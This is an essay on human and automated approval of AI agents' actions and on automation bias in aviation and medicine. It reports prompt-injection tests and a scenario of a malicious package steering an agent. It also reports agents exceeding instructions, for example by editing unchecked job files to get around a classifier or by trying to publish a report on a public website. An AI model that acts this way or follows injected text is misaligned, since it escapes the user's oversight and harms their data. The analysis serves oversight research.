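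Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's *auto mode*. The classifier is a language model that allows or blocks each action in place of the user.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

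In the same table, testers rejected six commands that the classifier allowed. Adding a person as a second check would therefore have raised the total stopped to 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught 13.6% of the classifier's 116 misses, or about 16. They caught six, so the commands that fooled the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, and a few very deceptive ones could explain the gap. But an organisation that adds a human reviewer after a classifier should not assume that the reviewer will catch the usual share of the commands the classifier misses.

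Six extra catches among 1,053 dangerous commands is about one in 175. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, people would have to answer about 175,000 prompts for each extra catch, which would take about 240 hours at five seconds a prompt. That might be worth it to protect a bank's customer records, but not a hobby project.

The experiment did not measure how often either side blocks harmless commands. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, it would block about 40 harmless actions for every 9 dangerous ones. These mistakes would cause little disruption, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task.

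### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the experiment to announce that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team subscribers. It also built the classifier to block commands much like those in the test.

The testers had little reason to care, because they were working in unfamiliar surroundings with no project of their own to lose. They also may not have known which files mattered. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Even if developers working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands, they would catch only 54%, far fewer than the classifier, so low stakes are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

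The experiment's low stakes matter more when estimating the value of a second check. If careful developers caught half of the classifier's 116 misses, they and the classifier together would stop 995 commands, or 94.5%. The experiment is good evidence that the way people typically click through approvals adds little, but poor evidence about how much a system's owner would add by paying attention.

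The decline from 17% to 5% fits the idea that people stop reading prompts after seeing many harmless ones. But testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so unless the research company randomly chose when each tester saw the dangerous command, part of the decline may come from differences between testers.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The comparison also relied on a model to grade the harm and included only sessions that Anthropic's safety software had already flagged, from users who let the company analyse their data.

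A difference in flagging rates alone could reverse the result. If the software flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions.

A third comparison concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm hired by Anthropic, made 720 such attempts against each of three Anthropic models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against the company's latest models with permission checks switched off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The test included no human reviewers.

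### What the text of a command leaves out

Independent researchers tested auto mode on harder cases in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their test, AmPermBench, is built from 128 instructions about running computer systems, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. The user's goal is always clear, but the agent may have to work out exactly what the instruction covers. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", but the system also lists similarly named jobs belonging to other tickets or other people.

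The test used the version of auto mode available in April 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| The 160 actions that the classifier examined | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |

The classifier never examined the other 93 actions because they were edits to files inside the project. Auto mode allows these edits on the grounds that developers can review and undo them later. In the test, however, some of those files controlled jobs and stored data. When the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent could edit the list of jobs instead without any check.

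The 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 89% catch rate are hard to compare because the tests required different judgements. Anthropic planted obviously dangerous commands, while Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They warn against comparing their figure even with Anthropic's 17% miss rate on 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. AmPermBench also used simulated systems and predates the improvements Anthropic made before August.

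AmPermBench did not test people, so it can't show that they would do better than Anthropic's classifier. A user might do better because she knows which job she meant to cancel. The classifier receives only her messages and the agent's proposed actions, and it cannot look up who owns a job. Anthropic's review of the classifier's misses fits this explanation. In most of them, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. But a user who skims could easily miss that the agent is about to cancel job 4819 instead of 4812.

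In other cases, neither the user nor the classifier can tell what a command will do. The effect of `make clean && make` depends on a file in the project that defines "clean". It might delete only old build files, or it could delete the source code and its entire history. The developer sees the same prompt either way, so reading it more carefully won't help her.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called Caper. Caper first runs each command in an isolated container and records which files change and which network connections the command attempts. A language model then evaluates those effects, and if it rejects them, Caper restores the earlier state.

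One test of Caper used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroys a protected file, each paired with a harmless task that uses the identical command. Harm occurred in 72% of the dangerous tasks without any approval, 63% with auto mode and 8% with Caper. Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless tasks. When the same language model had to judge without the record of effects, it blocked 62% of the harmless tasks because it couldn't reliably tell them from the dangerous ones.

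The result for auto mode may not apply to the product as sold, because the researchers ran it with another company's agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier. An attacker could also write a tool that is harmless during the trial run and does damage later. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that an approver needs to know a command's effects, and this should apply to human approvers too.

### Approving plans instead of actions

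Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which is plausible. The developer sees the plan when she is already thinking about what she wants, and she can compare its goals with her own. She also loses no finished work by rejecting it.

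But the gap could arise without any difference in attention. Suppose a developer objects to 3% of individual actions, and each plan covers 16 actions. If her objections are independent, she will object to at least one action in 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Developers may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another method, reasons that have little to do with safety. Developers who ask for a plan may also be more careful to begin with.

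A fairer comparison would be to plant the same dangerous step in a plan and in a single prompt, and count how many people caught it in each. In its experiment, Anthropic planted commands only in single prompts.

A plan can pass careful review and still lead to harmful actions. "Update the database" may be a reasonable step, but the command that carries it out might also delete three tables. The agent may also depart from the plan when something goes wrong. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. No sensible plan would have included that step, so a person who had approved the plan would have had no chance to object.

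Asking for approval at a few points during the task is a compromise. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred this to a single confirmation at the end, but that preference does not show that people catch more errors this way.

### What the alternatives still ask of people

*Limits set in advance* let a user permit or forbid types of action once instead of answering each request. She then has to predict which actions will be safe in situations she hasn't seen. A rule that allows all Python programs, for example, allows almost anything her account can do.

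Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Writing rules stopped fewer of the actions that went too far than approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to respond to approval prompts. Most of the actions that went too far happened because a person explicitly approved them.

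Isolated environments limit the damage an agent can do, whatever it attempts. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, describes one in Claude Code that restricts both network access and the files that commands can reach. Someone still has to decide what to put in the environment and which connections to allow. If a developer leaves a live customer database in the environment, isolation won't protect it. If the agent needs internet access, it may also be able to send data out. Anthropic calls isolation safe but laborious, because each new ability needs its own configuration.

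*Classifiers that escalate* handle routine actions themselves and refer a case to a person when they can't settle it. When the classifier blocks an action in auto mode, the agent usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again. By then she may have been away for hours, and she has to work out whether the agent keeps trying to do something dangerous or the classifier keeps making mistakes. She also needs to know what the agent has done in the meantime, but only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues said they log or audit agents' actions.

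*Human approval for high-stakes changes* saves reviewers' attention for the cases that matter most. Anthropic still recommends that people review such changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers use. In the survey of 203 developers, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

Asking for approval only of high-stakes actions requires someone to define "high-stakes" before the agent starts. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a framework for agents that operate computers, lists payments, deletions, passwords, changes to permissions and messages to outsiders. It recommends choosing a form of oversight to suit each. A payment of £5 and one of £50,000 may need different treatment, and a harmless-looking edit to a settings file can shut down a website.

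Showing people fewer approval prompts will probably not be enough by itself. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before many prompts had tired them.

### Replacing approval or redesigning it

Supporters of automating routine approval can point to the size of the gap in Anthropic's experiment. Agents also now work for longer and take more actions, so the number of prompts grows while human attention does not. The researchers Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing agents itself wears people down. A company can also improve a classifier for all its users at once. After Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked auto mode and suggested fixes, the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

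If a thousand developers all use the same classifier to check their agents, an attacker who finds a way past it may get past it everywhere, whereas if they each check their own agents, some may stop an attack that fools the others.

The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmation does not keep people safe, but does not conclude that a classifier is enough. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a blog post on Anthropic's article of the same name, he notes that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands and calls for more independent evidence that it can resist prompt injection. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files with a particular tool, and that tool then steals the user's data. The command would look like an ordinary part of the work. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that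 could cause harm.

The argument for redesigning approval prompts is that people have failed because the task is badly designed. When a prompt shows only a command, developers have to predict its effects, often without the information they need. Salerno and colleagues recommend telling users whether they can undo an action and letting them reject a whole approach as well as a single step. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired.

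Developers seem to want something similar. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, developers asked for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible in more than half of the responses. Developers who inspect the exact changes to their code also reported approving four of the seven types of action more carefully, perhaps because they are used to having something concrete to check. But these survey answers can't show how many dangerous commands people would catch with a better prompt.

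For now, the evidence favours letting a machine handle routine approvals, especially where users would otherwise turn off the prompts. The evidence is weaker for removing people from decisions that depend on what the user meant, because AmPermBench found that the classifier was poor at those. An agent that finds several old jobs could ask the developer which ones are hers, and she could answer without judging a command. In the survey, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

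## Arranging the review so that the person does not simply follow the machine

A reviewer usually sees a case with the machine's answer already attached. A bank employee opens a payment that software has rated high-risk, and a radiologist opens a scan on which software has circled a spot. Either could examine the evidence without the machine's answer, but few workplaces ask them to. An organisation can decide when reviewers see that answer, what the machine shows with it and what else they must consult. Which of these choices helps depends on why people follow machines.

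### Following an aid against reliable gauges

The psychologist Linda Skitka describes the best-known experiment on automation bias in *Automation*, a report to NASA, and in a 1999 article with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. The researchers had 80 students do a simplified version of a pilot's work on a computer. Each student had to keep a target centred with a joystick and press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were.

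The aid failed in 12 of 100 events. In six, it did not announce the event, and students with the aid missed 41% of these. Students without an aid missed 3% of the same six. In the other six, the aid recommended an action that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed 65% of these recommendations. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six.

The aid was still worth having. Students with it handled 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events that the aid got right and about six fewer on the others.

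Trained pilots made a similar mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning display falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire, yet nearly all of them shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. An organisation therefore learns little about what its reviewers will do by asking them how they would handle a wrong output.

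### Saved effort, anchoring and self-doubt

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why people follow machines, and they call for different remedies.

One possible explanation is that the aid saves effort. Watching four gauges while steering is tiring, and the aid makes it unnecessary most of the time. Skitka's group compares this to social loafing, people's tendency to try less hard when they share a task with others. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds (the correlation was 0.44 for missed events and 0.66 for false recommendations). But students with the aid reported trying as hard as those without it, and they steered no better, so any effort they saved did not go into steering.

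Another reason people follow the machine is *anchoring*, in which the first answer a person sees pulls her judgement towards it. A radiologist who reads "probably malignant" may look for signs of malignancy and find some. This can happen even if she studies the scan for a long time, because she may have the wrong question in mind.

The third is self-doubt. The reviewer notices that the evidence contradicts the machine but concludes that she has made a mistake. Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who has not followed events closely may assume that he has missed something before he suspects the computer.

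Self-doubt can be reasonable. Suppose a physician classifies heart sounds as normal or abnormal and is right 80% of the time, and she believes that her software is right 96% of the time. If that is so and their errors are independent, the software is right in 86% of their disagreements, and she should defer to it. But if the software has deteriorated without her knowledge and is right only 60% of the time, it is right in just 27% of their disagreements, and she should keep her own answer. She can't tell which situation she is in by thinking harder about the heart sound.

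The students had no such excuse, because the researchers had told them that the gauges were always correct.

The evidence is mixed on whether people defer to computers because they regard them as authorities. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be an ordinary response to advice.

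### Radiologists and physicians who received wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether experience protects people from simply following the machine. In their study, which Sánchez summarises, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

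| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The right-hand column is in effect the catch rate. Experience more than doubled it, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from bad advice, because the left-hand column includes the help radiologists got from good advice. The readings also had no consequences for patients, and real products are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but people might be less ready for them.

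In a smaller study, false alarms from the AI had no measured effect on very experienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. The AI sometimes marked a harmless variation as a possible aneurysm. In these cases, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

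With so few readers, the difference from the mammography result could be chance, but differences between the experiments might also matter. An expert can look at the marked spot on an artery and recognise a variation she has seen many times, while a mammogram rating is a graded judgement that can't be made from a single spot. The mammography experiment also began with a run of correct suggestions.

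Both studies concern wrong outputs, while a third experiment in Sánchez's review looked at cancers that the AI failed to mark. Ten breast-screening readers in the National Health Service found a median of 71% of these cancers without AI prompts and 39% with them. The sample is tiny, and the researchers had chosen an unusually large share of difficult cases, but the result resembles the students' failure to notice events that the aid did not announce.

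AI can still be worth using in radiology, because an accurate system can find enough additional cancers to outweigh the ones that readers miss by relying on it. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Rearranging the review aims to keep those gains while reducing the number of cancers missed through reliance on the AI.

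Wrong advice from language models misleads physicians too. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a model's suggestions. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the six suggestions for some of the physicians, who reasoned less accurately than those given the unaltered versions. The trial shows that physicians who have taken such a course still need other protection, though, as Sánchez points out, it can't show whether the course reduced the harm because it included no untrained physicians.

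### Heart sounds and a failing machine

All these experiments used machines that were occasionally wrong. Schlicker and colleagues tested whether people notice when a usually accurate machine breaks down. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors still working under supervision and 11 experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from what they believed was an AI system with 96% accuracy.

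The researchers made the advice right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

The participants' accuracy with the advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. While the machine was reliable, they did worse than it did alone. From the second block on, they did better than the machine but worse than people judging without it.

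In the last block every piece of advice was wrong, so the 58% is also the share of wrong advice that participants caught. Guessing at random would have given 50%. A participant who realised this could have scored 100% by always doing the opposite of what the system advised, but after the experiment only 12.5% of participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% reported noticing it.

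Half of the participants saw the advice before they listened. The other half listened, gave their own answer and stated how confident they were, then saw the advice and could revise. This second order is a *cognitive forcing* technique, which makes people think about a case before they can accept an answer. It made no difference overall, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to help. In the last block, the participants who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first.

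The evidence for that reversal is weaker than it looks. The groups' results diverged across the four blocks by more than chance would readily explain. But on the last block alone, a simple test shows that a gap of that size would appear about 9% of the time even if the order made no difference. The experiment is decent evidence that judging first did not help here, but poor evidence that it does harm.

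The initial answers of participants who judged first showed how well people did without help. These answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but participants' confidence in them fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. This pattern fits self-doubt better than saving effort or anchoring, because these participants had already done the work and formed their own answer before seeing the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% may have led people to question themselves instead of the machine, but they call this finding exploratory.

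In the laboratory experiment, participants heard only the heart sounds, without the vital signs and other information a physician would normally have. The machine deteriorated quickly and always in the same order, so fatigue or practice may have affected the results. The researchers also can't tell whether the wrong advice or the mismatched pictures had more effect on the results in the last block. Real faults may come and go, or affect only some patients, which would make them harder to notice.

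### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported a more hopeful result from an earlier experiment. Online, 199 participants had to replace ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates, using AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. The experiment tested three ways of making people think: asking for their own answer first, making them wait for the AI's answer, and showing that answer only on request. Taken together, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when the AI simply presented its answer with an explanation. People disliked the designs that worked best, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy effortful thinking.

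Several differences could explain the conflict with the heart-sound experiment. Most people know roughly which foods are high in carbohydrates, so someone who has already picked the rice has a reason to reject advice about the broccoli. A physician judging a faint murmur has much less basis for rejecting advice, especially from a system with a stated accuracy of 96%. The positive result also combines three designs, and judging first may have contributed less than the others. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it is not known which of them matters.

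Having people judge before they see the machine's advice has a drawback even where it works, because people who hold on to wrong first answers also reject good advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions improved physicians' diagnoses if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards.

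Suppose judging first raises a reviewer's catch rate from 30% to 50% but also raises her false override rate from 3% to 6%. Over 1,000 outputs:

| Machine's error rate | Wrong results, machine's answer first | Wrong results, judging first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 104 |
| 20% | 164 | 148 |

With these figures, having the person judge first is worthwhile only if the machine is wrong more than about 13% of the time, or if its errors do more harm than false overrides do.

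Collecting reviewers' first answers also helps reveal when the machine's accuracy declines, even if the reviewers then give in to it. Assume again that the software's errors are independent of those of the physician who is right 80% of the time. The software disagrees with her first answer on 26% of sounds when it is right 90% of the time, on 44% when its accuracy falls to 60%, and on 80% when it is always wrong. Few of the physicians in the experiment noticed the decline, but counting disagreements could have revealed it within about a hundred cases. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once, are better placed to detect a malfunction than a physician treating one patient.

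This takes time, because the reviewer must record her first answer before she sees the machine's. A hospital could ask for it in a random tenth of cases and still have enough to count. It also needs a rule for cases where the two answers differ. If the reviewer settles them alone, she faces the same doubt as the participants in the heart-sound experiment, so it may be better to send those cases to a colleague who sees neither answer.

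### Explanations that people can check

An explanation should let a reviewer see where the machine went wrong, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Spitzer and colleagues tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. Some worked alone, while the others received output from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

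| Format | Model's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain in accuracy over working alone | Wrong diagnoses followed | Correct diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis without an explanation | 75% | 5.0 points* | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons | 65% | 2.5 points* | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% | 91–94% |

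The gains with an asterisk could be due to chance. The ranges reflect whether the accompanying text was itself correct.

Step-by-step reasoning was clearly associated with the best results. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures do not support that claim. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with no explanation. The improvement came more from following correct diagnoses.

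Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may also come from a more accurate model. The version that reasoned step by step got 16 of the 20 cases right, one more than the version without explanations. If nearly every radiologist follows a correct answer, that one additional case could account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points between the two groups. The advantage remained after statistical adjustment for whether the model's output was correct, but it was no longer significant when the analysis included only cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format. That second check removes the cases in which the format could matter most, so it doesn't settle the question either.

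The ranked list of five diagnoses did the most harm. In three of the seven cases where its first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one was lower on the list, yet radiologists still tended to choose the first. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that seeing five named options makes people feel that nothing is missing. Listing alternatives may therefore not encourage thought as a designer might expect.

Other experiments found even less benefit from explanations. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, 56 people received advice on whether to manoeuvre left or right. Those with a display designed to make the aid more transparent followed 61% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 51% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), participants judged the tone of reviews and answered questions from a law-school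 admission test. Explanations made them more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

The effect of an explanation probably depends largely on whether it makes the answer easier to check. When Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help, explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers if they made verifying a route much easier than finding one. People can check a highlighted path by seeing whether it hits a wall, but evaluating a fluent paragraph about a diagnosis takes much the same knowledge as making the diagnosis.

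Sánchez proposes a similar account of why AI has helped more with detecting spots on images than with open-ended diagnosis. In one trial, GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92% on written cases, while physicians scored 76% if they could consult it and 74% if they could not. The trial didn't test why, but physicians who cannot tell good advice from bad may ignore much of the good advice. Sánchez also warns that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations for the same prediction. A reviewer may therefore be convinced by an explanation that had nothing to do with how the machine reached its answer.

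For the bank employee, "new payee, unusually large amount" is a poor explanation because it is equally true of a fraud and a payment to a builder. "No message from the customer mentions this payee" is much better because he can open her messages and find out that it is false.

### Showing how sure the machine is

Many systems can display a confidence figure for each output, which reviewers can in principle use to decide where to look. Suppose software produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and marks 200 as uncertain, including 70 of the wrong ones. A reviewer who glances at all 1,000 might catch 30% of the 100 errors, or 30. If she instead studies the 200 uncertain outputs and accepts the other 800 without looking, she might catch 60% of the 70 errors among those 200, or 42.

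Then a fault adds 100 errors to the original 100, and the software presents all the new ones with high confidence. The reviewer who studies only uncertain outputs still catches 42 of the 200 errors. If she had kept glancing at every output, she would have caught 60. Displaying uncertainty works best against errors that the machine's makers understood, and a malfunction may corrupt the confidence figure as well as the answer.

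There is little experimental evidence that showing people the AI's confidence improves their decisions. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) asked people online to predict from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. When shown the AI's confidence, participants relied on the AI more when it was more likely to be right. But their final predictions did not become more accurate, perhaps because they knew little that could help when the AI was unsure. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments and also found no detectable benefit from confidence statements on average. Schlicker and colleagues recommend uncertainty indicators but did not test any.

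The heart-sound experiment shows the danger of an out-of-date accuracy figure. The physicians knew the system's supposed average accuracy from its validation, so deferring to it looked sensible long after it had stopped being so. An organisation that displays such a figure should calculate it from recent cases at its own site. If the system also shows its confidence in each output, the organisation can check whether about 90% of the outputs marked "90% sure" are right. If only 70% are, the display will make people trust the machine too much.

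### Evidence from outside the system

A reviewer who is unsure whether to trust herself or the machine needs another source of evidence, such as a second instrument for a pilot or a blood test for a physician. That source helps only if it can be right when the machine is wrong. A confidence score from the same software, or a second program that uses the same faulty sensor, adds little.

But making independent evidence available is not enough. The students in the flight experiment had perfectly reliable gauges on the same screen as the aid, and the pilots had five other signs of an engine fire.

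People can fail to use evidence even when they see it after every decision. In two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since the drug worked equally well or equally badly for everyone. After each decision, the doctors saw whether the patient had recovered, and at the end they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

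| | Working drug (105 doctors) | Useless drug (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effectiveness for "barely sensitive" patients | 51 | 47 |
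| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The doctors' own choices kept them from seeing some of the evidence. With the working drug, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only about three untreated, far too few to learn how patients do without the drug. But this can't be the whole explanation. With the useless drug, they left about 19 of the 30 "barely sensitive" patients untreated, saw most of them recover anyway, and still rated the drug 47.

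The doctors were volunteers from an online survey platform who knew nothing about the disease beyond the AI's classifications and the recoveries they saw. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification may be sensible in that position, and that a warning that the system was experimental might have changed the result. Even so, it is fairly safe to conclude that organisations shouldn't rely on busy people to work out recovery rates in their heads. A table comparing treated and untreated patients under each label would have made the AI's mistake obvious.

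Adding a second reviewer may not reduce errors if both reviewers see the machine's recommendation. In a follow-up to the flight experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs did no better. On average, participants followed 54% of the aid's false recommendations. If two people each made this mistake independently and either could prevent it, a pair would make it only 29% of the time. But both members of a pair saw the same recommendation on the same screen, and the co-pilot also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do. A second reviewer who has not seen the machine's answer would be more independent, but would cost as much as the first.

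The same follow-up tested some simpler measures. Adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation had no effect, and neither did telling students that they must check each one. Explaining the two kinds of error that people make with automated aids reduced the share of false recommendations that students followed from 64% to 43%, but not the number of unannounced events they missed.

A general reminder to check may fail because people can acknowledge it without looking at anything. This is harder to do when they have to report a particular fact. Aviation Today mentions a study in which 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's state shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. The paper checklist may have helped because pilots had to look at the instruments themselves, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

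The bank could ask its employee to enter the date of the customer's last message about the payee before he approves a freeze. He would have to open her messages to find it, and would probably see the one about the builder. This might add half a minute to each case, or an hour and forty minutes to a queue of two hundred, so the bank may want to require it only for large payments. The bank would also have to keep the date off the fraud software's summary screen, or he will copy it from there.

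## Keeping the person attentive and skilled

A bank's well-designed review process can become a poor check within a year because of how the work affects the reviewer. His mind wanders more after he has seen thousands of correct outputs, and he gets little practice at investigating because the software now does it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in the early 1980s, when the machines in question mostly ran chemical plants, power stations and aircraft.

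### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, which operators used to gain by running the plant every day. Experienced operators bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. After years of only watching, experienced operators may perform like beginners, and may be unable to tell whether the plant is behaving oddly because of a fault or because of their own clumsy adjustments. They also need more skill than usual when they take over, because they do so only when something has gone wrong.

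Monitoring an automated system is hard because so little happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Managers can make operators write down readings every hour, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. If the company bought the computer because it makes better or faster decisions than people, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

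Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators almost never practise on a real failure. She also reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills.

Her paper is an argument that draws on industrial experience and a few studies, and it contains no experiment of its own. It also covers three effects that call for different remedies:

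| Effect | Develops over | What restores performance |
|---|---|---|
| Attention falls during a watch | Minutes to hours | A break |
| The person loses track of what the system is doing | Minutes to hours | Time to catch up |
| Skill decays | Months | Practice |

Lapses in attention and loss of skill need different remedies. A short break may help a skilled pilot whose mind has wandered, but a pilot who has forgotten how to navigate needs training.

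### Attention during a watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a plain clock face with a pointer that moved one small step every second. Participants watched it for two hours and had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened 12 times each half hour.

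Participants missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. When they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance did not decline. Telling them how they were doing also largely prevented the decline.

Bainbridge overstates Mackworth's findings in citing them as proof that nobody can watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. His participants still caught 72% of the signals at the end of two hours. The task was also unusually hard because each signal vanished at once, whereas an operator has many chances to notice a warning light that stays on. On the other hand, the signals came every two and a half minutes on average, while a well-run plant may go months without a serious fault.

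People's minds also wander during more realistic work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator and asked them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots' thoughts had nothing to do with the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was on, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the display that tells pilots how to steer.

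### Losing track of the system

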